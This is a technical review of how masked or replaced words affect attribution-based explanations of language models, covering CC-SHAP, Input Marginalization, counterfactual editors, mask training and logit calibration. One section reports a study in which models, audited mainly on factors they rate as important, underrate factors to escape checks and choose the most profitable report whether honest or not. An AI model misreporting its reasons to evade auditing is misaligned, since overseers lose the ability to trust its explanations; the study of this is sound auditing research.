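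The auditor alters the same input in the same way for the answer and the explanation. If replacing "your" with a padding token disrupts whatever the model writes next, "your" gets extra credit in both attribution vectors. Suppose the extra credit doubles the total for each output token. In a second scenario, the padding token does equal damage whichever word it replaces, so all three words share the extra credit equally.

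| Effect of the replacement | Answer | Explanation | Cosine | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Extra credit for "your" | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Equal extra credit for all | 0.52, 0.27, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.52 | 0.77 | −1 |

The model's reasons are the same in every row, but an auditor who required a score of 0.5 would fail the explanation in the first row and pass it in the other two. Comparing ranks instead of sizes removes the effect of equal damage, but not the effect of damage tied to a particular word. Replacement could also lower the score if it disrupted the answer and the explanation in unrelated ways.

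Repeating the measurement might not expose the problem. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP three times on seven models, the scores hardly varied even though the models wrote different explanations. The scores could be stable because the explanations drew on the same input words each time, or because the scores came largely from whatever replaced the masked words.

### What each version puts in place of a word

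In describing their original method, Parcalabescu and Frank mention only "masking" and do not name a replacement token. They built on SHAP, whose software defaults to three dots for a model without a mask token, but they may have used something else. SHAP can also replace a run of removed tokens with a single replacement, which would shorten the text. Their follow-up on models that process images and text, *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2025), gives deletion and masking as examples of how to remove a token.

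Two later versions use padding. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) computes CC-SHAP for 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Phishing emails detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% |
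| Wizard, 7 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% |

Kuikel and colleagues interpret the high scores as a sign of strong self-consistency, but the same Llama 2 model never averaged above 0.09 on any of the five tasks in the original study. Padding may explain the difference, since Himelstein and colleagues found that 16 padding tokens could make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produce gibberish. The two Llama models also labelled most phishing emails legitimate, so their answers may have depended little on the text. If so, the division in step 3 would enlarge any small effects that remained, including those of the padding. But the two studies also used different tasks, prompts and texts, and Wizard scored low with the same kind of replacement.

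*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025), the larger study, covers more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. It uses LIME, which requires less computation than Shapley values, and replaces missing words with padding. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average cosine was only 0.08 to 0.16 across four sets of questions, so padding does not always produce high agreement. However, the comparison excluded punctuation and formatting tokens, which may be among the tokens that disrupt a model most when replaced.

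They also ran a form of integrated gradients with an embedding as the baseline. On one set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. The model looks much more self-consistent by the second measure, but the attribution method, baseline and software version all changed together.

LIME and integrated gradients also disagreed about which explanations were best. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the two methods chose the same one as most consistent about 20% of the time and overlapped within the top three about 60% of the time. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree about as often. A comparison with chance, like the one in *ICE*, would have shown this.

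Admoni and colleagues then trained models to prefer the explanations that scored highest. Agreement rose under the attribution method used in training, but the gains mostly did not carry over to other methods. They conclude that each method measures a different kind of importance. The models could also have learned to write explanations that respond to padding in the same way as their answers. Admoni and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because cosine similarity also improved, although they trained only on rank correlation. But both scores come from the same attributions, so an error in those attributions could raise both.

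None of these studies recomputed the agreement after changing only the replacement token, so the token's effect on CC-SHAP is a prediction that nobody appears to have measured. *SyntaxShap* (2024), a method for explaining generated text, provides some evidence that the effect could be small. It reports minimal differences between several ways of removing a token, but its tests used sentences of 5 to 15 tokens and did not compare answers with explanations. An auditor could test the prediction by computing CC-SHAP with padding, dots and deletion on the same explanations. As a control, the auditor could have the model produce an unrelated sentence after the answer, since high agreement with that sentence could not come from shared reasons.

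### Stated reasons and measured behaviour

An auditor can also ask a model which parts of the input mattered and check the reply by changing those parts. *Walk the Talk?*, by Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), warns that explanations that misrepresent how a model reached its answer can lead people to trust the model too much. But checking everything takes a lot of resources, and the choice of what to check can affect what a model reports.

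Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this choice in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026). A model answers a question and rates the importance of each factor, such as a person's identity or behaviour, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces each factor three times and records the share of replacements that change the answer. The penalty for each factor is the squared difference between its rating and this share.

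Concentrating checks on the factors that a model rates as important rewards the model for underrating factors. Suppose that replacing a factor changes the answer half the time. If the auditor checks the factor with three trials, an honest rating of 0.5 still brings an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083, because the results vary by chance. A rating of 0 brings no penalty, because the auditor never checks the factor. If the auditor instead checks every factor equally often, whatever its rating, a rating of 0 brings an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 per check, so the model does better with the honest rating.

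Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated agent that maximised its score. When the auditor checked factors in proportion to their ratings, the agent wrongly rated 37% of them as zero. The remaining 63% probably had no influence, so zero was the honest rating. When the auditor set aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings, the agent reported honestly on about 98% of factors.

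In another test, five Qwen and DeepSeek models almost always chose the most profitable report, honest or not, when the prompt listed each possible report's expected reward. They adapted much less when the prompt only described the rule. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow such an incentive, but it does not show that they usually hide their reasons to avoid checks.

The gender example comes from a set of questions about social bias. Helen and John both get difficult maths questions in a job interview. Helen does badly, while John does well and gets the job. When asked who is good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John".

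| Factor | Model's rating | Share of replacements that changed the answer | Chance of a check, by rating only | Chance of a check, 10% set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.0 | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 | 56% | 52% |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 | 39% | 37% |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 | 6% | 7% |

The last two columns apply the rules to an auditor who can check one factor. An auditor guided only by the ratings would never discover that identity mattered. An auditor who set aside 10% of the checks would discover it in about one such case in 50. That rate is useful across thousands of cases but not for judging a single decision. Zhang and colleagues note that an auditor can direct more of these checks to sensitive factors.

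The example is weaker evidence of gender bias than it looks. Zhang and colleagues describe the identity change as a swap between the two people. If the altered text said that John did badly and Helen did well, the right answer would be "Helen", so even an unbiased model would change its answer. It is stranger that changing the behaviour had no effect, because swapping the performances should also reverse the answer. Either the model ignored how the candidates performed, or the edit did not swap their performances. An auditor would have to read the altered texts to find out which.

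How a test defines a changed answer can also mislead. In another case, a model replied "Not provided in the text" to a question about ten paragraphs, and altering any one of them changed the reply. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model depended on all ten and misidentified the reasons for its reply. But they compared answers as exact strings after minor clean-up, so a reply such as "The text does not say" would have counted as a change. Paraphrasing the paragraphs, as Yang and colleagues did in their bias audits, would show how often the reply's wording changes even when the paragraphs' meaning stays the same.

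Zhang and colleagues also repeated the measurements with two other ways of rewriting the factors. The average match between ratings and behaviour barely changed, but the measured influence of individual factors shifted noticeably. An auditor can therefore be more confident about a model's overall score than about a finding that it hid its reliance on one factor, such as gender.

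## Filling the gap with plausible text

If blanks and special tokens produce inputs unlike the model's training data, an obvious remedy is to fill the gap with other real words. Another language model, the filler, usually generates them. The result reads like ordinary text, but the attribution now depends on the filler's predictions as well as on the model under audit.

### Input Marginalization

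The best-known version for text is Input Marginalization, which Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. It is a form of conditional replacement. The auditor masks one word, has BERT list the words that could stand there, runs the classifier on each version and averages the outputs, giving likelier words more weight. For a text $x$ whose $i$-th word is missing, the probability of class $y$ is

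$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

where $V$ is BERT's vocabulary. The first factor comes from BERT and the second from the classifier. The attribution is the fall in log-odds:

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{-i})}{1 - p(y \mid x_{-i})}$$

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Putting a padding token where the second comma was lowers this to 0.890, so the comma gets a score of 2.5. BERT gives "a" a likelihood of 0.009 in that place, and the classifier's output is then 0.977. It gives "not" a likelihood of 0.002, with an output of 0.457. If all the other candidates leave the output at 0.979, the average is

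$$0.989 \times 0.979 + 0.009 \times 0.977 + 0.002 \times 0.457 \approx 0.978$$

and the comma's score falls to 0.07, which is more sensible for a comma.

Summing over every candidate replacement takes more than 30,000 runs of the classifier per word. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a likelihood below one in 100,000, which left 791 on average and hardly changed the scores. Words that people had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method, compared with 0.175 when padding replaced them.

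The main test of Input Marginalization works like the deletion score for images. It replaces the highest-scoring words in 700 film-review sentences one at a time, up to a fifth of each sentence, and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's output, so lower is better. Input Marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 when word scores were computed with the unknown-word token and 0.528 with padding. The test's replacement words came from BERT, as they do in Input Marginalization.

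### The critique by Pham and colleagues

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) begin their critique, *Double Trouble*, with that overlap. They repeated the test, adding plain deletion as a rival removal method and a second version of the test that deletes words instead of having BERT replace them. The table gives the areas, so lower is better.

| Removal method behind the scores | Film reviews, BERT replaces | Film reviews, test deletes | Sentence pairs, BERT replaces | Sentence pairs, test deletes |
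|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input Marginalization | 0.492 | 0.473 | 0.282 | 0.391 |
| Deletion | 0.507 | 0.424 | 0.333 | 0.251 |
| Padding token | 0.497 | 0.437 | 0.324 | 0.280 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.505 | 0.446 | 0.364 | 0.374 |

Input Marginalization ranks first whenever the test uses BERT to replace words, but last in both tests that delete words, where the deletion method ranks first. Each method does best when the test removes words the same way the method does, so neither kind of test can show which method is better.

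Pham and colleagues therefore added four other measures. Two of these involve removing each example's highest-scoring words, by deletion or with BERT, and training new classifiers on what is left, which avoids testing a classifier on text it never learned to handle. A better explanation leads to lower accuracy in the new classifier. In six comparisons on film reviews, only one difference was significant. It favoured deletion (74.6% against 76.2%, *p* = 0.037), but one such result in six could easily be chance.

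A third measure was how well the scores agreed with words that people had highlighted. Deletion did better overall than Input Marginalization on film reviews, sentence pairs and long reading-comprehension passages, although such agreement does not measure faithfulness. The fourth measure was whether scores change when the classifier does. After Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, 71% of the deletion scores on film reviews changed sign, compared with 62% of the Input Marginalization scores.

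They did not run every measure on every dataset, but outside the test that, like the method, uses BERT, they found no evidence that the method beats leave-one-out with deletion. One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so there was little to correct.

The other reason is a property of the formula. Let $q$ be the likelihood that BERT gives to the original word, and $r$ the classifier's average output over the other candidates. Measured in probabilities, the attribution is

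$$f(x) - \bigl[q\, f(x) + (1-q)\, r\bigr] = (1-q)\,\bigl[f(x) - r\bigr]$$

In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT guesses "hot" with a likelihood of 0.9997, so the word's attribution cannot exceed 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on it. Predictable words like this are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of the tokens in film reviews and 65% in the long passages, and the likelihood it gave these correct guesses averaged between 0.81 and 0.86.

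Pham and colleagues go too far in concluding that the method always gives easily guessed words a score near zero, because the method uses log-odds. If a confident classifier outputs 0.999 and $q$ is 0.98, but its output averages 0.10 over the other candidates, the probability falls only to 0.981 while the log-odds fall by 4.3, more than the comma's 2.5 under padding. For less confident classifiers and for words as predictable as "hot", their conclusion holds on either scale.

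### A pronoun that the context gives away

As in the sentence about the women's football team, a penalty for "she" can disappear from the attribution when the context makes the pronoun predictable, even if the audited model ignores that context. In an invented example, a hiring model that ignores first names gives "Maria led the sales team, and she doubled its revenue" a score of 0.60, and would give it 0.70 if the pronoun were "he". With "Maria" in the context, a filler restores "she" 98% of the time and picks "he" otherwise. The attribution of "she" is therefore 0.02 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.002, although the pronoun is the only sign of gender that the model uses.

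A defender of the method could reply that −0.002 is correct for a different question, namely how much "she" adds once a reader knows everything else in the sentence. After "Maria", it adds almost nothing. That is a reasonable result for an auditor who wants to know which words carry new information.

But the low score reflects BERT's ability to infer Maria's gender from her name, which the hiring model in this example cannot do. The score therefore does not show whether the hiring model would treat Maria differently if she left out the pronoun.

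Pham and colleagues considered dropping the original word from the average but rejected the idea because the remaining candidates can be so unlikely that the text becomes out of distribution again. For a pronoun, dropping the original word would amount to swapping "she" and "he", which an auditor can do without a filler.

An auditor who wants to keep the filler can remove all the signs of gender together. Kim and colleagues give a version of the formula for several words, in which BERT guesses one word and then guesses the next given the first, so the name and the pronoun tend to match. If half of the resulting pairs are female and score 0.60, and half are male and score 0.70, the average is 0.65. The pair's attribution is then −0.05, 25 times that of the pronoun alone. This makes the penalty visible, though it does not show which of the two words mattered.

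### Filling many gaps at once

Removing more words also damages the text more, which leaves more for a filler to repair. LIME deletes about half of a text's words on average, which lowered the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifiers by 16 to 26 points. They modified LIME so that BERT filled each gap with its most likely prediction.

The modified LIME did better than the original in the retraining test, where lower accuracy is better. After the 30% of words that scored highest were removed, new classifiers reached 70.8% accuracy with the modified LIME and 77.5% with the original. The test deleted words in this case, so the gain cannot come from the modified LIME and the test both using BERT. The modified scores agreed slightly less well with human highlights. Even so, the results suggest that realistic replacements are more worthwhile for LIME, and probably for Shapley values, than for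 leave-one-out.

### The counterfactual editor

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a filler to test attributions rather than compute them. The filler, which they call an editor, rewrites only the words that an attribution method ranks highest, in order to reverse the model's decision. The editor should need fewer changes when the method has found the words that determined the decision.

To train the editor, they took labelled texts and masked between 5% and 50% of the tokens at random. Each training example consisted of the masked text, its label, a special marker and the original text, so the editor learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. They built three editors, from two sizes of Pythia and from GPT-J, all of them open decoders. The test then works as follows:

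1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the audited model ranked second.
3. Run the audited model on the editor's version.
4. If the prediction has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The table shows the percentage of tokens masked with the smaller Pythia editor, averaged over 200 texts per dataset. Lower is better, and failed attempts count as 50%. The audited models are the two versions of Gemma-2b from the perplexity experiment.

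| Attribution method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Fine-tuned: long reviews | Fine-tuned: news | Off-the-shelf: short reviews | Off-the-shelf: long reviews | Off-the-shelf: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
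| SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

For the fine-tuned model, gradient length did best on both sets of reviews. On short reviews, the editor reversed 66.5% of the predictions using gradient length, compared with 22.5% using a random order. Integrated gradients did no better than random there, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five steps along the path, so its scores may have been poor approximations. For the off-the-shelf model, most methods were within a few points of random, and none consistently beat random on news.

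On the fine-tuned model, masking and deletion ranked the methods much as the editors did, so the gradient would probably have come first there too. On the off-the-shelf model, masking and deletion gave different rankings, while the editors agreed with one another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take that agreement as a reason to trust the editors, but all three editors had learned the same task in the same way, so they could share an error.

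The test also depends on what the editor can write. If a classifier relied on one actor's name to predict "negative", a correct attribution method might mask another actor's name in a positive review, but the editor would be unlikely to fill the gap with the one name that reverses the prediction. The correct method would then do badly on the test. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention the opposite risk, that an editor may reverse predictions by exploiting a shortcut.

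### Replacements written by large language models

More recent methods prompt a general-purpose model to write the replacements. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text with some words masked and required it to leave the other words unchanged. It filled the gaps in ten versions to keep the predicted label, and in another ten to change it without using synonyms of the important words. LIME's linear model then produced the attributions.

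The researchers tested BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 for each of three tasks, and compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important. They measured agreement with AUROC, which here is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one by attribution.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
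| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%. The largest is suspicious. Random scores would give 0.5, so LIME's 0.255 on grammar means that it tended to rank the marked words near the bottom. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on grammar, well above LIME-LLM, and 0.664 on hate speech. A mistake about the sign or the class being explained could produce such figures, but noise from deletion alone would not. The comparison with integrated gradients is more informative. LIME-LLM's gain over that method is small and depends on the filler, and with GPT-4.1 as the filler it fell behind on two of the three tasks.

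The method also builds in assumptions about which words matter. It favors masking words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and gives the filler a target label. This should bring the scores closer to what people expect, but it could also make unexpected shortcuts harder to find.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) compares replacing words with deleting them. Its method, ConceptX, estimates Shapley values for the content words of a prompt by measuring how much the meaning of the model's response changes. To leave out a word, ConceptX either deletes it or replaces it with a neutral word from GPT-4o mini or with an antonym.

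One test used 240 prompts, such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO.", to audit for gender bias. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases, while TokenSHAP, a method that deletes tokens, did so in fewer than a tenth. However, ConceptX scores only content words, and the example above has three or four of them, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two at least half of the time.

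The direct comparisons show no consistent advantage for written replacements. Amara and colleagues deleted the top-ranked word from film-review sentences and measured the change in sentiment. For Gemma 3, the change was 0.281 when the ranking came from deletion and 0.252 when it came from neutral replacements. For Mistral, the figures were 0.247 and 0.253. They also deleted the top-ranked word from prompts designed to make Mistral produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time with no defence, 24.2% with the ranking from deletion and 28.1% with the ranking from neutral replacements. Testing by deletion could favour the ranking based on deletion, but neither ranking was consistently better when the word was swapped for an antonym instead.

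### Edits that change too much

A language model asked to change one thing in a text often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. When they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it no longer began with a vowel, the model also corrected the typos.

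One such review had a reward of −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points, when the typos are the likely cause. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. Its reward was −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. For a text $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\bigr)$$

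where $R$ is the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ are rewrites without and with the attribute. Both texts in the comparison have been through GPT-4o, so the corrections cancel out. As typos became more frequent, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. A gender audit could violate the first condition. If GPT-4o made a CV's tone warmer whenever it changed the candidate from a man to a woman, only the female version would be warmer, and the difference would count as an effect of gender. Paraphrase controls have the same weakness,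 because a paraphrase that doesn't change the gender wouldn't add the warmth either.

### The filler's own associations

Even when a filler changes only the masked word, its replacement reflects the associations it has learned. Suppose a hiring model scores any CV 0.08 lower if it contains "she" instead of "he", whatever the occupation. The filler tends to insert "she" in a nurse's CV and "he" in an engineer's.

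| CV | Filler's likelihood of "she" | Attribution of "she" | Verdict at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.9 | −0.008 | No reliance |
| Engineer | 0.2 | −0.064 | Reliance, against "she" |

The auditor would report a bias against women only in engineering, although the model penalises both women equally. The scores differ because the filler assigns the original word a different likelihood in each occupation. When "he" and "she" are the only candidates, dividing each attribution by one minus that likelihood gives −0.08 in both rows, the same result as swapping the pronouns. Readers can make this correction if the auditor publishes the likelihood beside the score.

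The choice of filler can change the scores substantially. When Kim and colleagues trained their filler, BERT, further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They considered this an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. The drop may also be the effect that Pham and colleagues describe, because a filler trained on many film reviews should predict "film" more easily.

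A language model used to fill the gap can also fail to produce usable text. Mihaila and colleagues tested LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely, and it produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech examples. They suspect safety filters were the cause. An auditor of a hate speech detector could lose most of the relevant texts this way. Retrieval infill avoids both problems, but the resulting text is stranger.

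## Training or calibrating the model to handle missing words

Another remedy is to leave the gap in the text and adapt the model to handle missing words, rather than fill the gap with something that suits the model. Most versions do this with extra training, but one that needs less computation corrects the model's outputs afterwards.

### Training on texts with words removed

To address their concern about out-of-distribution inputs, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch. The copy had the same label but kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They chose the tokens at random because using LIME or integrated gradients would have taken hundreds or thousands of model runs per text. The resulting classifiers were 0.7 percentage points less accurate on average across six datasets, but much more robust to altered texts.

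The copy keeps its label even if none of the remaining words support it. One review cut down to "the film of" may be labelled positive and another negative. The model cannot tell them apart, so its best output is the share of such fragments that are labelled positive, perhaps 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model towards the probability of each label given the remaining words. Conditional replacement tries to compute the same probability if the model's probabilities for full texts are accurate, but it needs a second model to write the missing words.

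The copies kept at most half of their tokens. This suits sufficiency tests, which keep few words, better than leave-one-out, which removes only one.

### Masking half of each batch

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) trained a model on texts with anywhere from 0% to 100% of their tokens masked. They left half of each batch unchanged to preserve the model's performance on ordinary texts. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate from the full range and masked that share of the tokens at random. Encoders need this extra training because pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, while a test of an explanation may mask all of them. Fine-tuning without masks can also make a model lose its ability to interpret the mask token.

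They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each, and compared nine attribution methods.

Training with random masks does not guarantee that the model can handle the masks an auditor chooses. In a 20-word review with two sentiment words, masking four words at random hides both sentiment words only about 3% of the time, but masking the four words that a good attribution method scores highest would hide both. Madsen and colleagues therefore added a statistical check. They ran the fine-tuned model on randomly masked validation texts and recorded the distribution of its internal numbers. They then masked the highest-scoring words in the test texts, calculated how unusual the resulting internal numbers were relative to that distribution, and combined the results into one *p*-value per dataset. A low value means that the masked texts are out of distribution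 for the model, but they acknowledge that a high value does not prove the texts are in distribution, because the check may have missed a difference.

Their faithfulness test masks the top tokens (for example, the top 10%), recomputes the attributions for the masked text, masks the next 10%, and continues until no words are left. Recomputing matters when a text contains the same evidence twice. In a review with both "superb" and "brilliant", "brilliant" may matter little until "superb" is masked. An explanation counts as faithful only if the model performs worse than it does under random masking.

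Methods that work by masking words, such as leave-one-out, were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients. Training the model with masks also made some of the gradient methods more faithful. Part of the masking methods' advantage may come from their similarity to the test, which also masks words, and training with masks does not remove that similarity. One of the nine methods searches for the masking order that scores best on the test, so its score is not independent evidence that it explains the model well.

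### A fine-tuned copy for testing explanations

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original model unchanged and fine-tunes a copy used only to test explanations. It addresses two problems with ROAR, an older retraining test of the kind Pham and colleagues used. ROAR retrains a model on inputs with gaps chosen by an explanation, so the new model can learn the right answer from the pattern of gaps, and every explanation method needs its own round of training. F-Fidelity removes parts of the input at random during fine-tuning, so the gaps do not depend on any explanation and one copy can test every method.

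F-Fidelity also limits how many words it removes at once. Suppose the copy was trained on texts with up to 10% of their words missing, and an explanation picks out 40 words in a 100-word text. Removing half of those 40 would take out 20 words, which exceeds the 10% limit used in training. F-Fidelity instead removes 10 of the 40 at random and averages the results over repeated random selections.

To check whether this works, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and added increasing amounts of random noise, assuming that each noisier version was worse. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. For one set of explanations of image classifiers, the ordinary removal test scored −0.81 and F-Fidelity scored 0.60, where 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse.

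On text, the ordinary test already ranked the versions almost perfectly, for both film reviews and yes-or-no reading questions, so F-Fidelity had almost nothing to improve. On the reviews, F-Fidelity averaged 0.99 and the ordinary test 1.00. Zheng and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution inputs may be a smaller problem for text, and recommend simpler tests where a model tolerates missing words.

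This is the best evidence that text models don't need any of these remedies, but the main experiments used LSTMs trained for each task, not large decoders that answer prompts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that an off-the-shelf decoder was much more sensitive to the choice of replacement than a fine-tuned one. The comparison was also easy, because the noise increased in steps of 20%. Telling an explanation from a much noisier copy is easier than choosing between LIME and SHAP, and removal methods have changed the ranking of those two in other experiments.

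### Correcting the logits

Retraining is expensive, and an outside auditor usually cannot do it. MCal, the correction by Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its logits. They argue that missingness bias is often a superficial shift in the outputs rather than a flaw deep in the model.

Let $z'$ be the list of logits for a masked text. MCal replaces it with

$$W z' + b$$

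where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets, one per class. Each new logit is thus a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. For a question with four possible answers, $W$ has 16 numbers and $b$ has 4. If masking makes a model choose answer A too often, a negative offset for A can correct this.

To find the 20 numbers, the auditor runs the model on pairs of texts, one full and one masked. The target $y$ is the class that the model predicts for the full text, whether or not that prediction is right. The loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of that class:

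$$-\ln \mathrm{softmax}(Wz'+b)_y = \ln \sum_c e^{(Wz'+b)_c} - (Wz'+b)_y$$

The auditor chooses $W$ and $b$ to make the average loss as small as possible.

This loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never runs below the surface, so it has no false minima where the search could get stuck. Because the model does not change, $z'$ is a fixed list of numbers and every entry of $Wz'+b$ is a linear function of $W$ and $b$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it remains convex when its inputs are linear functions. Subtracting a linear term and averaging over many pairs also preserve convexity. Retraining a whole network offers no such guarantee, because its outputs depend on its weights in a far more complicated way.

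Convexity guarantees the best fit to the clean predictions among maps of this form. It does not guarantee better attributions.

Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate map for each masking rate, using rates from 0% to 90% in steps of ten points for text. For a new masked text, they use the map with the closest rate. Leave-one-out removes a single word, which in a 100-word text gives a masking rate of 1%. The closest map is then the one for unmasked texts, so the correction does little or nothing.

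Another limitation of using a single map for all rates is that it may not change the ranking of the words. In a two-class model with the negative logit fixed at 0, the map turns the positive logit $z$ into $az + c$. This multiplies every Shapley value on the logit scale by $a$, so the ranking stays the same if $a$ is positive. The ranking can change if the model has more classes, if different rates have separate maps, or if the auditor explains probabilities instead of logits.

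### Results on medical questions

For text, Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced missing words with "UNKWORDS" and averaged the missingness bias over the masking rates, where a lower average is better.

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
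| Retraining on masked questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Dividing all logits by one number | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| A separate scale for each logit | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA. Blocking attention was the next best treatment on MedQA, but it left about 28 times as much bias as MCal. It reduced the bias much less on MedMCQA. Retraining left slightly more bias on MedQA than no treatment.

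The comparison with retraining was slightly uneven because Sridhar and colleagues retrained one model on questions with each word masked half of the time, but fitted a separate MCal map for every masking rate. A single map usually did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on tabular data, retraining sometimes overtook MCal. The results are therefore stronger evidence for fitting a correction to each masking rate than for correcting logits instead of retraining.

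The table's MedMCQA figure for dividing all logits by the same positive number looks wrong. This division never changes which answer has the highest logit, and the bias formula counts only the highest, so the row should match the first one. It does on all three tabular datasets and nearly does on MedQA, but on MedMCQA the figure is four times as high as in the first row. This could be a misprint or a fit that went badly wrong, and it is a reason to be more cautious about the MedMCQA column.

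MCal's own low scores are also less surprising than they look. At the minimum of its loss, the slope with respect to each offset is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{softmax}(Wz'+b)_c\bigr] = p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of full texts that the model assigns to class $c$. The fit thus forces the average probabilities on masked texts to match the class shares on full texts. The bias formula compares almost the same things, except that it counts the top answers instead of averaging probabilities. A low bias shows that the fit worked on new questions. It is weak evidence that the model's response to any particular missing word has become more accurate.

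Multiple-choice questions are also an unusual test because the classes are answer options, and option A is a different drug or disease in every question. The measured bias is therefore a tendency to pick a certain option, whatever answer it stands for. A hate speech detector's labels have fixed meanings, so one that labels more comments hateful after masking might need a different correction.

### Better explanations for brain scans, but not yet for text

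An auditor wants better attributions as well as lower bias. Sridhar and colleagues measured attribution quality only on brain scans. They ran LIME and SHAP, with and without a single MCal map, on an image classifier that sorts scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour".

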